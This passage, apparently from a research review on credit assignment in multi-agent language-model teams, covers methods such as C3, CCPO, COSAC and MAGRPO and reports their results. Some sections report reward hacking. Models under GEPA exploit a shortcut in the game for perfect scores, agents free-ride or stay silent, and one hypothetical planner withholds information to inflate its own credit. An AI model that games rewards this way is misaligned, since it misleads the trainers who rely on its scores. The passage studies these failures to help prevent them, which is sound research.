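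Tran and Kiela's teams had no joint training. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coordinator with GRPO and kept its workers frozen. The coordinator writes out the whole team in one step, including which workers to create, what each should do and how their outputs connect. The researchers compared this team with a single worker on generated tasks that varied in five ways:

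- **depth**, the longest chain of steps that depend on each other;
- **horizon**, the number of intermediate answers to carry forward;
- **breadth**, the number of earlier results that one step combines;
- **parallel**, the number of independent parts;
- **robustness**, the number of steps with a false note planted in them.

With 7-billion-parameter workers, the team did better on everything except depth. With a much stronger worker, GPT-OSS-120B, the team was better only on robustness, where the single worker often accepted the false notes and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The setup favored the team, because its coordinator had trained on similar tasks and could call several workers, while the single worker had no extra training.

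On the public benchmark AIME24, Ke and colleagues report 66.25% for their system and 62.08% for the best ready-made worker. The coordinator was allowed at most one worker on this test and learned to hand over every problem whole, so the gain came from choosing a good worker, not from dividing the task. On BrowseComp+, a test of web research, the system scored 11.00% and the best single worker 8.56%, but the coordinator typically ran three or four searches in parallel. The paper compares costs only on AIME24 and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the coordinator was limited to one worker on both, so the comparison can't show whether the parallel searches were worth their cost.

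### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

Removal tests can show that a member contributes little, but not whether it would do more under different rewards. Dane Malenfant's preprint *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* varies the rewards directly in a small text game. Each of two members owns a case with four options of known value, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the partner can find out which. The game has three main stages:

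1. **Query.** Each member either answers an easy question for a private reward or pays to learn the unsafe option in its partner's case.
2. **Warning.** A member that queried can post what it learned on a shared board.
3. **Decision.** Each member chooses an option from its own case. The correct choice is the most valuable safe one.

In one example, a member has options worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe. With a warning, the member can choose the option worth 8.

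The easy question pays 0.35, a correct decision pays 0.15, and each member gets another 0.50 if both decide correctly. A query costs 0.10 and gives up the easy question's reward. If a member chooses correctly only after a warning, its payoffs are:

| | Partner queries | Partner takes the easy question |
|---|---|---|
| **Member queries** | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| **Member takes the easy question** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

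Querying is the better choice only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query too. If the penalty for a query is above 0.15, a member gets more reward from the easy question whatever the partner does. However, up to a penalty of 0.30, both members would still get more reward if both queried.

Malenfant ran 45 episodes per model at each cost. These are the query rates:

| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
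|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 52.2% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 7.8% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

Sol's query rate fell from 98.9% to 4.4% as the cost of a query rose from 0.15 to 0.40, and it switched cleanly to the easy question. The query rate alone would not have revealed the problems with Muse and Fable. Muse's rate fell similarly, but for a different reason. At a cost of 0.40, only 3.3% of its members produced valid output throughout the game, and it never earned the easy question's reward. Fable queried in more than half of cases when queries were free, but a correct warning led to a correct decision only 5.6% of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost.

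As teams grew from two members to ten, Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% to 14.7%. Sol's query rate stayed at 96.0%, but its team success rate still dropped to 68.9%, because a team succeeded only if all ten members decided correctly.

The cost sweeps tested prompted models that had never trained together. They show that some models help less when the stated cost of helping rises, but they don't show that joint training produces free-riding. Malenfant also fine-tuned several smaller models, but on scripted examples and target actions rather than the team's reward.

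### Models that queried at a private loss

In a second experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behavior so that the team succeeded if and only if the tested model queried. The experiment then varied the model's share of the team reward without changing the total. With two members, querying pays the model more when

share > 0.35 + query cost.

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needs a share above 45%. Each model made 3,015 decisions, and in 1,395 of them querying would lower its own payoff.

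When querying meant a private loss, Sol and Nemotron never queried, while Opus did in 46.3% of cases, Muse in 70.2% and Fable in 97.9%. The models understood the payoffs, answering at least 99.7% of separate questions about them correctly. In its written explanations, Fable typically acknowledged that the easy question had the higher payoff but said it would not put its partner at risk for a small gain. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choice, but they make an arithmetic mistake unlikely.

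Sol and Nemotron followed the stated incentives most closely, so they were the least helpful partners when their share was small. Fable's result also shows that a single test can generalize poorly. Fable almost always queried here, where a query was certain to help, but rarely did in the full game once queries had a substantial cost.

### Perfect scores without a query

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews records of earlier attempts and rewrites its own prompt to raise the score. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Muse had found that the most valuable option was unsafe in every case the game generated, so choosing the second most valuable always worked.

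To expose the shortcut, Malenfant kept the optimized prompts and changed which options were unsafe. Team success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on value, and to zero when the least valuable option was always unsafe. Muse scored 89.1% and 100% on these versions with its original prompt, so neither version was too hard.

The Opus results show why each prompt needs its own test. All three of Opus's optimized prompts scored 100% on the original game. The one that queried every time also scored 100% on both altered versions, while the two that almost never queried failed just as Muse had. A removal test on the original game would have found the query stage worthless for those two prompts. That finding would be correct for the original game, but the test also has to include tasks on which the shortcut fails.

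### CREDIT

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), which also optimizes prompts and leaves the model's weights alone. For each training case, it creates four twins that look identical to the members but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It then replays each twin with and without a member's query. The value of the query is

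score with the query − best score with the easy question instead.

This counts both the query's cost and the reward the member gave up. A member earns credit only if it queries in all four twins and the smallest of the four differences is positive. CREDIT optimizes querying, warning and using the warning separately before optimizing them together.

With its three CREDIT prompts, Muse reached 100% team success on all three versions of the game and queried every time. The gains were smaller for OLMo-7B, an open model, whose team success on the original game was 42.2% with CREDIT and 2.9% with GEPA.

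It is less clear that the credit itself produced the gains. If an unwarned partner guesses correctly in one of the twins, the query lowers the team's score there from 0.775 to 0.55, which is enough to cancel the credit. According to the paper's appendix, this happened with all three Opus prompts in the final stage of optimization. They earned no credit but still met the stopping rule, so the twins and the separate stages probably contributed more to their success.

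CREDIT prompts can also make a member query unnecessarily. When the least valuable option was always unsafe, the members could safely choose the most valuable one without a warning. Opus still queried every time, and the query never improved the score in the replays.

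## Giving each member its own credit

Instead of the shared team reward, a trainer can give each member a difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had if this member had done something else:

*Dᵢ* = *R*(the team as it ran) − *R*(the team with member *i*'s message replaced).

In rollout 2 of the four-rollout example in the first section, the planner worked out the whole answer, and the solver's near-empty reply still received an advantage of +1. Blanking that reply leaves the team's score at 1, so the solver's difference reward is 0. Suppose that blanking the solver in the other rollouts leaves the team without a correct answer. The last column puts the solver's difference rewards through GRPO's formula:

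| Rollout | Solver | Team score | Score with solver blanked | Difference reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a sound plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Returns a near-empty reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Works carefully from a wrong plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The near-empty reply no longer gains from the planner's success. But the −0.58 is not a lasting penalty, because any correct or empty reply to that plan would have left the score at 1 and received the same −0.58, and over many rollouts the effects on training cancel out. The formula also still does not fully separate the two members' work. In rollout 3, it compares a solver that had a wrong plan and little chance of success with a solver that had a sound plan.

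Wolpert and Tumer set out the theory of such rewards in 2001. One version subtracts the score the team would have got if the member had taken a fixed default action. Another subtracts the average score over all the actions the member might have taken. COMA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018) estimates that average with a critic, a second model that predicts the team's score. This works when members choose from a short list of actions, but a language model's action is a whole message, so a trainer can only sample some of the alternatives.

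### What individual credit can change

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting a score from a member's reward doesn't change the average direction of training, provided the score doesn't depend on what the member wrote. A difference reward therefore pushes a member in the same direction on average as the team reward, but can do so with less noise from the other members. This noise matters more in large teams. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *COSAC* that a shared reward is correct on average, but the randomness of many teammates can drown out one member's effect.

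This limits what individual credit can do about a lazy agent. In the earlier example, the planner reaches 70% accuracy alone, and the unpractised solver's early attempts lower it to 65%. The solver's difference reward for trying is −5 points on average, so training still suppresses its attempts. If the planner's message already contains the full answer, almost nothing the solver writes changes the score, so it can earn little credit. Individual credit helps most when a member's work is useful but its effect is hard to see.

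### Rerunning the team from the same point

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, solve the problem of unequal plans by comparing messages that start from the same point. Their method, C3, has four steps:

1. Run the team and save everything that comes before the message in question.
2. Have the same member write *n* alternative messages from that saved context.
3. Let the rest of the team continue from each alternative to the end *c* times, and average the final scores.
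4. Credit each alternative with its own average minus the average of the other alternatives.

In training, Chen and colleagues sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions to each plan. Suppose the solutions to plan A score 1, 1, 1 and 0, and those to plan B score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Plan A averages 0.75 and plan B 0.25, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. Each solution competes only with the other three solutions to the same plan:

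| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| **Plan B** | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |

The solver gains most by succeeding with a poor plan and loses most by failing with a good one. Both members get their credit from the same eight final scores, so this arrangement needs only 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate attempts by a pair.

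Earlier methods mostly predicted alternative outcomes because systems such as robots can't easily return to an earlier moment. In a text team, each member reads only the task, its instructions and earlier messages. If the log contains all of these, restoring it restores everything that affects what happens next. A rerun with a different message then has the same probabilities as the original run would have had with that message. Chen and colleagues call the resulting credit "exact", meaning that it has no bias, only sampling noise.

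The log must also include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who speaks next. If one component is random, the trainer can resample it, which adds noise but no bias. If a member has changed a database outside the log, restoring the text does not undo the change, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even exact credit applies only to the current team, so a plan that a better solver could use may receive no credit now.

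### How many reruns credit needs

For a message with *n* alternatives and *c* continuations of each, Chen and colleagues derive the noise in one alternative's credit as

variance = *σ*²*n* / (*c*(*n* − 1)),

where *σ*² is the variance of the final score after a given alternative. With four alternatives, four continuations of each and a 50% chance of success, the variance is 0.25 × 4 / (4 × 3) ≈ 0.083. The standard error is therefore 0.29, on a scale where the team scores either 0 or 1. Halving it takes four times as many continuations.

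The number of members does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect how well the method works, because a single message often matters less in a long chain. To check this, Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four continuations into two halves and compared the rankings that the halves produced. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They did this for the opening message of six untrained teams built on Qwen3-4B, leaving out cases in which either half gave all the alternatives equal scores:

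| Team | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-member chain | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two members alternating twice | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-member chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-member chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
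| Ten-member chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The first member of the ten-member chain is a Reader that only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. By the same arithmetic, getting two separate estimates to correlate at 0.5 would take about 65 continuations per alternative for this Reader, compared with one or two in the two-member chain. Those continuations would be better used on messages that affect the outcome.

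A critic could replace the reruns with predictions, but the one that Chen and colleagues trained ranked alternatives poorly. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per alternative, compared with 0.69 for C3's rankings from four continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. The critic was a small text encoder trained on 400 decision points, so a larger one might do better. However, training it on up to four times as many rollouts did not close the gap.

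### What C3 gained in training

Chen and colleagues trained a planner and solver built on Qwen3-4B with three methods. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which gets its advantages from a critic, and with MAGRPO, the shared-reward method of Liu and colleagues. Every method received eight final scores per problem. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, the pairs averaged these scores on MATH500 over five training runs:

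| Method | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| C3 | 82.8% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% |

On GSM8K, where there was little room to improve, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4%.

The 8.3-point lead on MATH500 probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained pair already scored 88.5%, and C3 raised that to only 89.5%. Much of the gain under the tighter limit may therefore come from learning to write solutions that fit within it.

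Chen and colleagues ran each method once with the longer limit. C3 used 120.0 million training tokens, MAPPO 191.9 million and MAGRPO 213.6 million. Averaged over four tests, C3 scored 2.3 points higher than the untrained pair, and MAPPO 1.2 points higher. The MAGRPO run broke down late in training. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 89.0% to 1.9%, and its replies grew to the maximum length, which inflated its token count. These results measure accuracy and token use, so they don't establish whether C3 made either member less likely to become lazy.

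### What to put in place of the removed message

A trainer has to choose what to replace a member's message with. Using a blank measures the value of the member's presence, but training needs a measure of whether the message was better than that member's usual ones. The trainer can get this by replacing it with another message from the same member.

If the reference is a blank, every alternative message at one point in the conversation is measured against that same blank. A poorly chosen reference shifts all their credits by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But the shift varies from one point to another, which distorts comparisons between members, and more reruns don't remove this distortion. Chen and colleagues tested the shift on 150 questions with a three-member team. For the messages that mattered most, the shift averaged close to zero across questions, but its size on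 individual questions was about 0.20. Part of that 0.20 is sampling noise, because the estimate is rarely exactly zero even when the true shift is. They found no detectable difference between deleting the message and replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

Sampling alternatives from the member works poorly when the member is already lazy. If a solver nearly always returns a blank, its four alternatives will probably all be blank, and each will earn zero. A trainer could add a working reply from an earlier version of the solver, but C3's proof of unbiasedness assumes that every alternative comes from the current version. Individual credit is easier to introduce before a member has stopped working.

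### A cheaper baseline for each role

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trains a Thinker that writes out reasoning and a Solver that reads it and answers. For every joint attempt, the Solver also answers the problem once without the Thinker. The Thinker's raw credit is

Δ = *R*(joint attempt) − *R*(Solver alone).

A similar calculation is impossible for the Solver, because removing it leaves no answer. Its reward instead combines the two scores after rescaling each to a common scale:

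*r* = *g* × joint score + (1 − *g*) × solo score.

The weight *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the Thinker has recently been helpful. When the Thinker adds little, the Solver's reward depends more on how well it performs alone.

CCPO later compares the credits within each problem, as GRPO does, which undoes much of the purpose of the Thinker's credit. The comparison already removes whatever all attempts at the problem have in common, so the remaining differences between solo scores are mostly luck. Suppose all four joint attempts succeed, while the four solo attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The Thinker's raw credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which become advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. A shared reward would have given four zeros. The solo attempts never involved the Thinker's messages, so these advantages don't reflect which message was better. The paper argues that CCPO can reduce noise, but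 it compares CCPO with a shared reward that has no baseline, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average.

The results are consistent with a small and uneven benefit. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained using GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. On the 40 problems of AMC23, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 25.0% to 35.0% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 57.5% to 45.0%. With OLMo 3 7B and a different training algorithm, it lowered the MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each result comes from one run. CCPO also had the Solver write twice as many answers, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

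After training, the researchers removed the Thinker and tested the Solver alone on MATH500. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points across three models, so the Thinker's messages had some value. They report no such test for pairs trained on the shared reward, so it is unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker less lazy.

The same paper also proposes SEPO, a method that needs no solo attempts. Each member rates its own contribution and its partner's, and these ratings move the reward slightly above or below the score for the final answer. A member that claims more of the credit gains when the answer is right and loses when it is wrong. This discourages members from always claiming more credit, but a member can still gain by doing so when it predicts that the answer will be right. With OLMo 3 7B, SEPO scored 87.0% on MATH500, the same as the shared reward.

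### Estimating credit for members who speak in sequence

Scoring every alternative can be expensive if the score comes from a robot trial or a large judge model. COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, uses only the scores from the original rollouts. It sorts each member's possible messages into categories and fits a simple formula that predicts the team's score by adding up one number per member:

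predicted score = *φ*₁(member 1's choice) + *φ*₂(member 2's choice) + …

The later members then write continuations from each point, as in C3, but the formula predicts their scores. A member's credit has a direct part, for its own choice, and an indirect part, for how that choice changes what later members do.

Suppose two members answer a question in turn. The fitted formula adds 0.3 if the first is right and 0.4 if the second is right. The first member is right half the time. The second is right 80% of the time after a correct answer and 40% after a wrong one, or 60% overall. When the first member answers correctly, its credit is

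0.3 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

Adding up separate contributions fails when the value of one choice depends on another. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a game in which two players earn +1 if they both choose odd or both choose even numbers, and −1 otherwise. The simple version of COSAC scored 0.144 on a measure of reward lost during learning, worse than the shared reward's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of choices lowered COSAC's score to 0.084. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size, from 150 for four members with five possible answers each to 1,125 for ten members.

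### COSAC on ten science questions

Deshmukh and colleagues then trained four copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on ten science questions from the ARC question set. The members answered in turn, each reading the earlier answers. The researchers varied the reward from correct consensus, which favors agreement on the right answer, to individual correctness. They measured the area under the learning curve, the average reward over all of training, so a team that learns sooner scores higher.

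| Reward | Method | Area under the curve | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | COSAC | 0.721 | 0.910 |
| Correct consensus | Shared-reward GRPO | 0.663 | 0.838 |
| Individual correctness | COSAC | 0.757 | 0.903 |
| Individual correctness | Shared-reward GRPO | 0.738 | 0.922 |

COSAC learned faster under both rewards, but plain GRPO with a shared reward ended 0.019 higher under individual correctness, a difference well within the error margins. The consensus result is not decisive either. The standard errors are 0.029 and 0.022, so the gap of 0.058 would be about 1.6 times its standard error if the two sets of runs were independent. Both methods used the same questions, so comparing them question by question could give a more precise estimate of the difference.

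The researchers also chose questions on which the members initially disagreed and had room to improve. They measured reward on the same ten questions they used for training, so a team could do well by learning those answers. The test therefore gives some reason to think individual credit speeds up learning when members must agree, but no evidence that the team would answer new questions better or that larger models would benefit equally.

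In a second test, four separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B worked together to write short Python programs, as planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer. COSAC's area under the curve was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for the shared reward (*p* = 0.051). One of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the average gain, and the two methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

COSAC needed no additional scores, but it needed much more text. Each training step used 12 rollouts with four members, or 48 messages. Four continuations from every member's message add 12 × 4 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 288 messages, which makes the total seven times as large. On this task, the additional scoring that COSAC avoided would usually have taken little compute compared with writing those messages, because it only involves running tests on a short program.

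COSAC's advantage should grow with the number of members. In an artificial game without language models, the shared reward did best with two players and the two methods were nearly equal with four. With ten, COSAC lost 0.102 of reward and the shared reward lost 0.125. C3 did worst in nearly every case, losing 0.244 to 0.273, because it used some of its limited supply of scores on reruns and had fewer left for training. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using the same eight endings for both members, but that approach doesn't scale well, since two alternatives at each of ten steps would produce 1,024 endings.

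### When credit depends on a partner's weakness

Suppose a planner alone solves 70% of problems, a solver alone solves 40%, and together they solve 80%. Removing each in turn gives the planner a credit of 40 points and the solver 10. These add up to only 50, because the members can solve many of the same problems. The Shapley value, the average over joining orders, divides the full 80 between them:

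| Order | Planner adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first | 70 | 10 |
| Solver first | 40 | 40 |
| **Shapley value** | **55** | **25** |

Now suppose the planner improves to 80% alone while the team stays at 80%. The solver's removal credit drops to zero, although its own ability hasn't changed. Its Shapley value drops only to (0 + 40) / 2 = 20. This remaining credit may keep the solver in training as a useful backup, but it can also reward the solver when it no longer adds anything to the team. The Shapley value is therefore the better choice for a trainer who wants a backup, and removal credit is better for one who wants the current team to score higher.

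The Shapley value also takes more computation, and the trainer has to calculate it from the messages in each rollout. A fixed value for each member would be the same in every rollout, so GRPO's comparison between rollouts would cancel it. Chen and colleagues list SHARP (2026) as a method that trains language-model teams with credit based on Shapley values.

A member might also raise its credit by making itself needed. For example, a planner that sends two messages could give the solver everything in the first, and removing the second would then change nothing. If the planner instead holds back a crucial number until the second message, removing that message makes the team fail. The second message therefore earns a credit of 1, although the team does no better than if the planner had sent everything at once. If the trainer applies this credit to everything the planner wrote, training also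 reinforces holding the number back.

C3 avoids this by scoring each message from its own starting point. Both opening messages lead to success, so neither earns more than the other, and only supplying the missing number earns credit. To give each member a single credit instead, a trainer should remove all of that member's messages together and rerun the other members. Otherwise the reference score depends on what the member wrote, and the proof that subtracting that score is harmless no longer applies. Rewarding influence, as Zhang and colleagues do, carries a similar risk.

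### Normalizing each member's rewards separately

When members receive different rewards, comparing each reward with a common average can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a planner's messages earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and a solver's earn 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean of all eight rewards is 0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Message | Reward | Advantage with common average | Advantage with member's own average |
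|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's better messages | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Planner's worse messages | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Solver's better messages | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Solver's worse messages | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

When members share one average as their baseline, training reinforces even the planner's worse messages and discourages even the solver's better ones. Dr. MAS (Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training in language-model teams to this shared baseline. It instead normalizes each member's advantages with that member's own mean and standard deviation, which requires no extra rollouts.

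The change makes no difference if every member appears once in each rollout and receives the same team reward, because the members' averages are then identical. It also cannot separate a member's useful work from a lucky partner's success, so the near-empty reply in rollout 2 would keep its +1. If one member's rewards barely vary, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large updates.

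### Credit in words

A language model can also read the log and explain which members helped. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as a critic that sees the whole episode and writes an assessment of each member. Further model calls turn the assessments into suggested changes, merge the suggestions from several episodes and rewrite each member's prompt. The weights stay the same, so this is not joint training.

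After five rounds, the method scored 56.0% on MATH, compared with 53.8% for TextGrad, the best of seven other prompting methods. In a game in which 20 members move a ball together, its average reward was 22.9, compared with 14.3 for TextGrad. The other methods also differ in how they rewrite prompts, so the gains may not come from individual credit alone. Written explanations can also be wrong, and the models' predictions in Lu and colleagues' tests often were. A trainer can use such explanations to find messages worth testing, then rerun the team to check them.

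### When the cost is worth paying

A shared reward is a reasonable starting point for two members when rollouts take little compute, and the next section covers how to train with it. C3 is the best-supported alternative for a short chain whose log records everything the members read, since its tree of alternatives needed fewer tokens than separate attempts. CCPO is harder to justify because it needs extra attempts and its pairing adds noise. COSAC makes more sense when there are many members and scoring takes a lot of compute, if the trainer can sort messages into meaningful categories.

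A small trial before training can show whether reruns are worthwhile. The trainer picks the message that seems most important, samples four alternatives to it, continues each one four times, and repeats this on a few hundred tasks. The continuations of each alternative are then split into two halves. If the two halves rank the alternatives in unrelated orders, the credit is mostly noise at that budget. If nearly all the alternatives lead to the same score, better credit won't help, and the trainer needs harder tasks or a different division of work.

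## Training every member on the same team reward

Estimating each member's credit takes extra rollouts or an extra model, and the estimates are often noisy. A trainer can instead give every member the same advantage and collect enough rollouts for chance differences to average out. In the earlier example, where the solver raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, about 3,200 rollouts would make the expected 5-point difference three times its standard error. On tasks where the team scores higher when more members work, an idle member lowers the score, so training can discourage idleness even if the trainer can't tell who was idle.

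Zarov and colleagues cite as a precedent the StarCraft players from 2020 and 2022 mentioned earlier, which needed only PPO and a team reward. But a StarCraft player chooses each move from a short list, while a member of a language-model team may write thousands of tokens before the team gets a score.

### Two models that write one program

Liu and colleagues' method, MAGRPO, applies this idea to models with separate weights. Each member writes several responses to a task, and the trainer combines these into joint attempts and scores each attempt.

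They also trained two 3-billion-parameter models to write Python functions together. One model writes a helper function and the other writes the main function, and neither sees the other's text. The pair earns reward for including both functions, then for valid syntax, then for passing tests, and finally earns a bonus if the main function uses the helper properly. Each requirement counts only if the pair has met the earlier ones.

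Some problems in HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming tasks, are too small to divide. Finding the length of a string is one. On such problems the pair can earn the bonus by merely wrapping one function in another, which made training unstable. The researchers therefore built a second set, CoopHumanEval, from problems that can be split. The table shows the percentage of tests passed:

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
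|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single 7B model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Prompted pair, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Trained pair, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained pair, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

With one turn each, the trained pair beat the fine-tuned single model only on the divisible problems. The comparison in the last row is less even, because the pair could correct its code after seeing error reports, while the single model wrote its answer once.

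Training also raised the score for using the helper from 22.7% to 83.4% on HumanEval, but the main function can use a helper it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues found that the helper sometimes held the core logic while the main function added only a fallback or decoration. If the fallback can solve the whole problem, the helper is redundant. Deleting the helper and rerunning the tests would show how often that happens.

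### Four copies with no assigned roles

Jha and colleagues train s³ with four members. The team scores 0 if no member finds the answer. If at least one does, the score is

1 − 0.25 × (tokens the team wrote / tokens it was allowed).

This gives members a small incentive to stay quiet. A member that uses its whole allowance lowers a successful team's reward by 0.25/4, or about 0.06, so its work has to raise the chance of success by roughly six percentage points to offset the loss.

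In one of their two tasks, each member holds a private number, and at least one member must submit all four in order. Nobody can succeed alone. The other task is the maze described earlier, where any member can find the exit without help. The researchers compared the team reward with several alternatives, testing four members on 32 new problems of each kind, six times over:

| Training | Number task | Maze |
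|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.6% | 84.9% |
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Reward for a member's own success | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | – |
| Team reward, no messages | – | 70.3% |
| Four solo-trained copies, success if any finds the exit | – | 80.2% |

Free-riding during joint training has rarely been measured, but the number task does measure it. When each member was rewarded only for its own correct answer, members increasingly read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent them. Late in training, the least active member sent nothing in 85% of teams. Among comparable teams, silent members were right about 4 percentage points more often than members that sent messages, but their teams succeeded about 6 points less often.

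The silent members showed little sign of staying silent on purpose. Their reasoning mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns, and in 47% they planned to send their number. Many had received a teammate's message before sending anything, then spent their later turns on the inbox. Training can apparently reinforce free-riding without the member reasoning about its payoff.

With the team reward, each member learned to broadcast its number about once, and only 8% of teams in the second half of training had a silent member. Rewarding a member for its own answer ignores what it did for the others. Counterfactual credit would reward it for sending a number the team needed, so this result isn't evidence against counterfactual credit.

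The maze results are less decisive. Most of the success came from scripted demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and a team trained without them solved 13.5% of mazes, compared with 15.1% for solo-trained copies. The trained team's 9.4-point lead over the solo-trained copies was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a 7.3-point lead with six members was. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, using models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

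### Avalon-M1's recipe

The company General Reasoning published the largest of these experiments as a preprint. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active per token. The same weights run the CEO and all its specialists, and every token any of them writes receives the same advantage.

Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Nemotron 3 Super on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments, which included rebuilding software in another programming language, managing investments and writing proofs. They compared 16 rollouts of each task and dropped groups in which every rollout scored the same. Each step used 200 groups (3,200 rollouts) at first and up to 900 (14,400 rollouts) later. The CEO had to work alone in about a fifth of rollouts.

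Even these batches may be small for the problem. Spread evenly over 147 environments, 3,200 rollouts would give each about 22. Zarov and colleagues say that long episodes, many members and many kinds of task make the training signal noisier, and they estimate that larger batches would still have helped.

The score is the total reward the organisation earns before it stops or runs out of time. If the CEO hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, the trainers subtract a penalty proportional to the shortfall. The penalty counts only hires, so hiring a specialist who then does nothing still avoids it. In several environments where a team can lose points, the trainers also leave out rollouts that earned exactly zero, because otherwise doing nothing could look better than trying and failing.

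### Why a deadline makes other members useful

Suppose a team has to write a program that passes 240 tests, and one member working alone gets 40 tests to pass per hour. A team of three spends its first half hour planning. After that, each working member manages only 30 per hour because it also has to read and write messages. The score is the number of tests passed when time runs out:

| Time allowed | One member alone | Three members, one idle | Three members, all working |
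|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 80 | 90 | 135 |
| No limit | 240 | 240 | 240 |

Without a time limit, everyone eventually finishes and gets the same score, so training neither favors the full team nor discourages the idle member. With a two-hour limit, the team loses 45 tests when the third member is idle, so rollouts in which that member works receive a higher advantage. If the limit is too short, planning uses up all the time and training favors working alone.

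The example depends on partial credit. If the team were rewarded only for passing all 240 tests, every member would get zero after two hours. Zarov and colleagues therefore favor environments that can measure progress at any moment, such as by the share of tests passed or the value of a portfolio. They raised the time limit from 2 hours to just over 5 during training. In a typical training step, 35 to 50% of rollouts reached the limit. The others earned no extra reward for finishing sooner.

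### What the organisation gained

During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers the CEO working alone as well as organisations with up to two, four or eight specialists, so part of the rise may not come from teamwork. Comparing these settings after training better isolates the benefit of the organisation.

Zarov and colleagues also ran two comparisons without teamwork. In one, a single member could not submit until it had written as many tokens as the eight-specialist organisation. In the other, eight copies worked separately and a further copy chose among their answers. The table gives scores in percent for five of the benchmarks and the average over all 14 on which both comparisons were run:

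| Benchmark | Alone | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | Alone, matched tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (research) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
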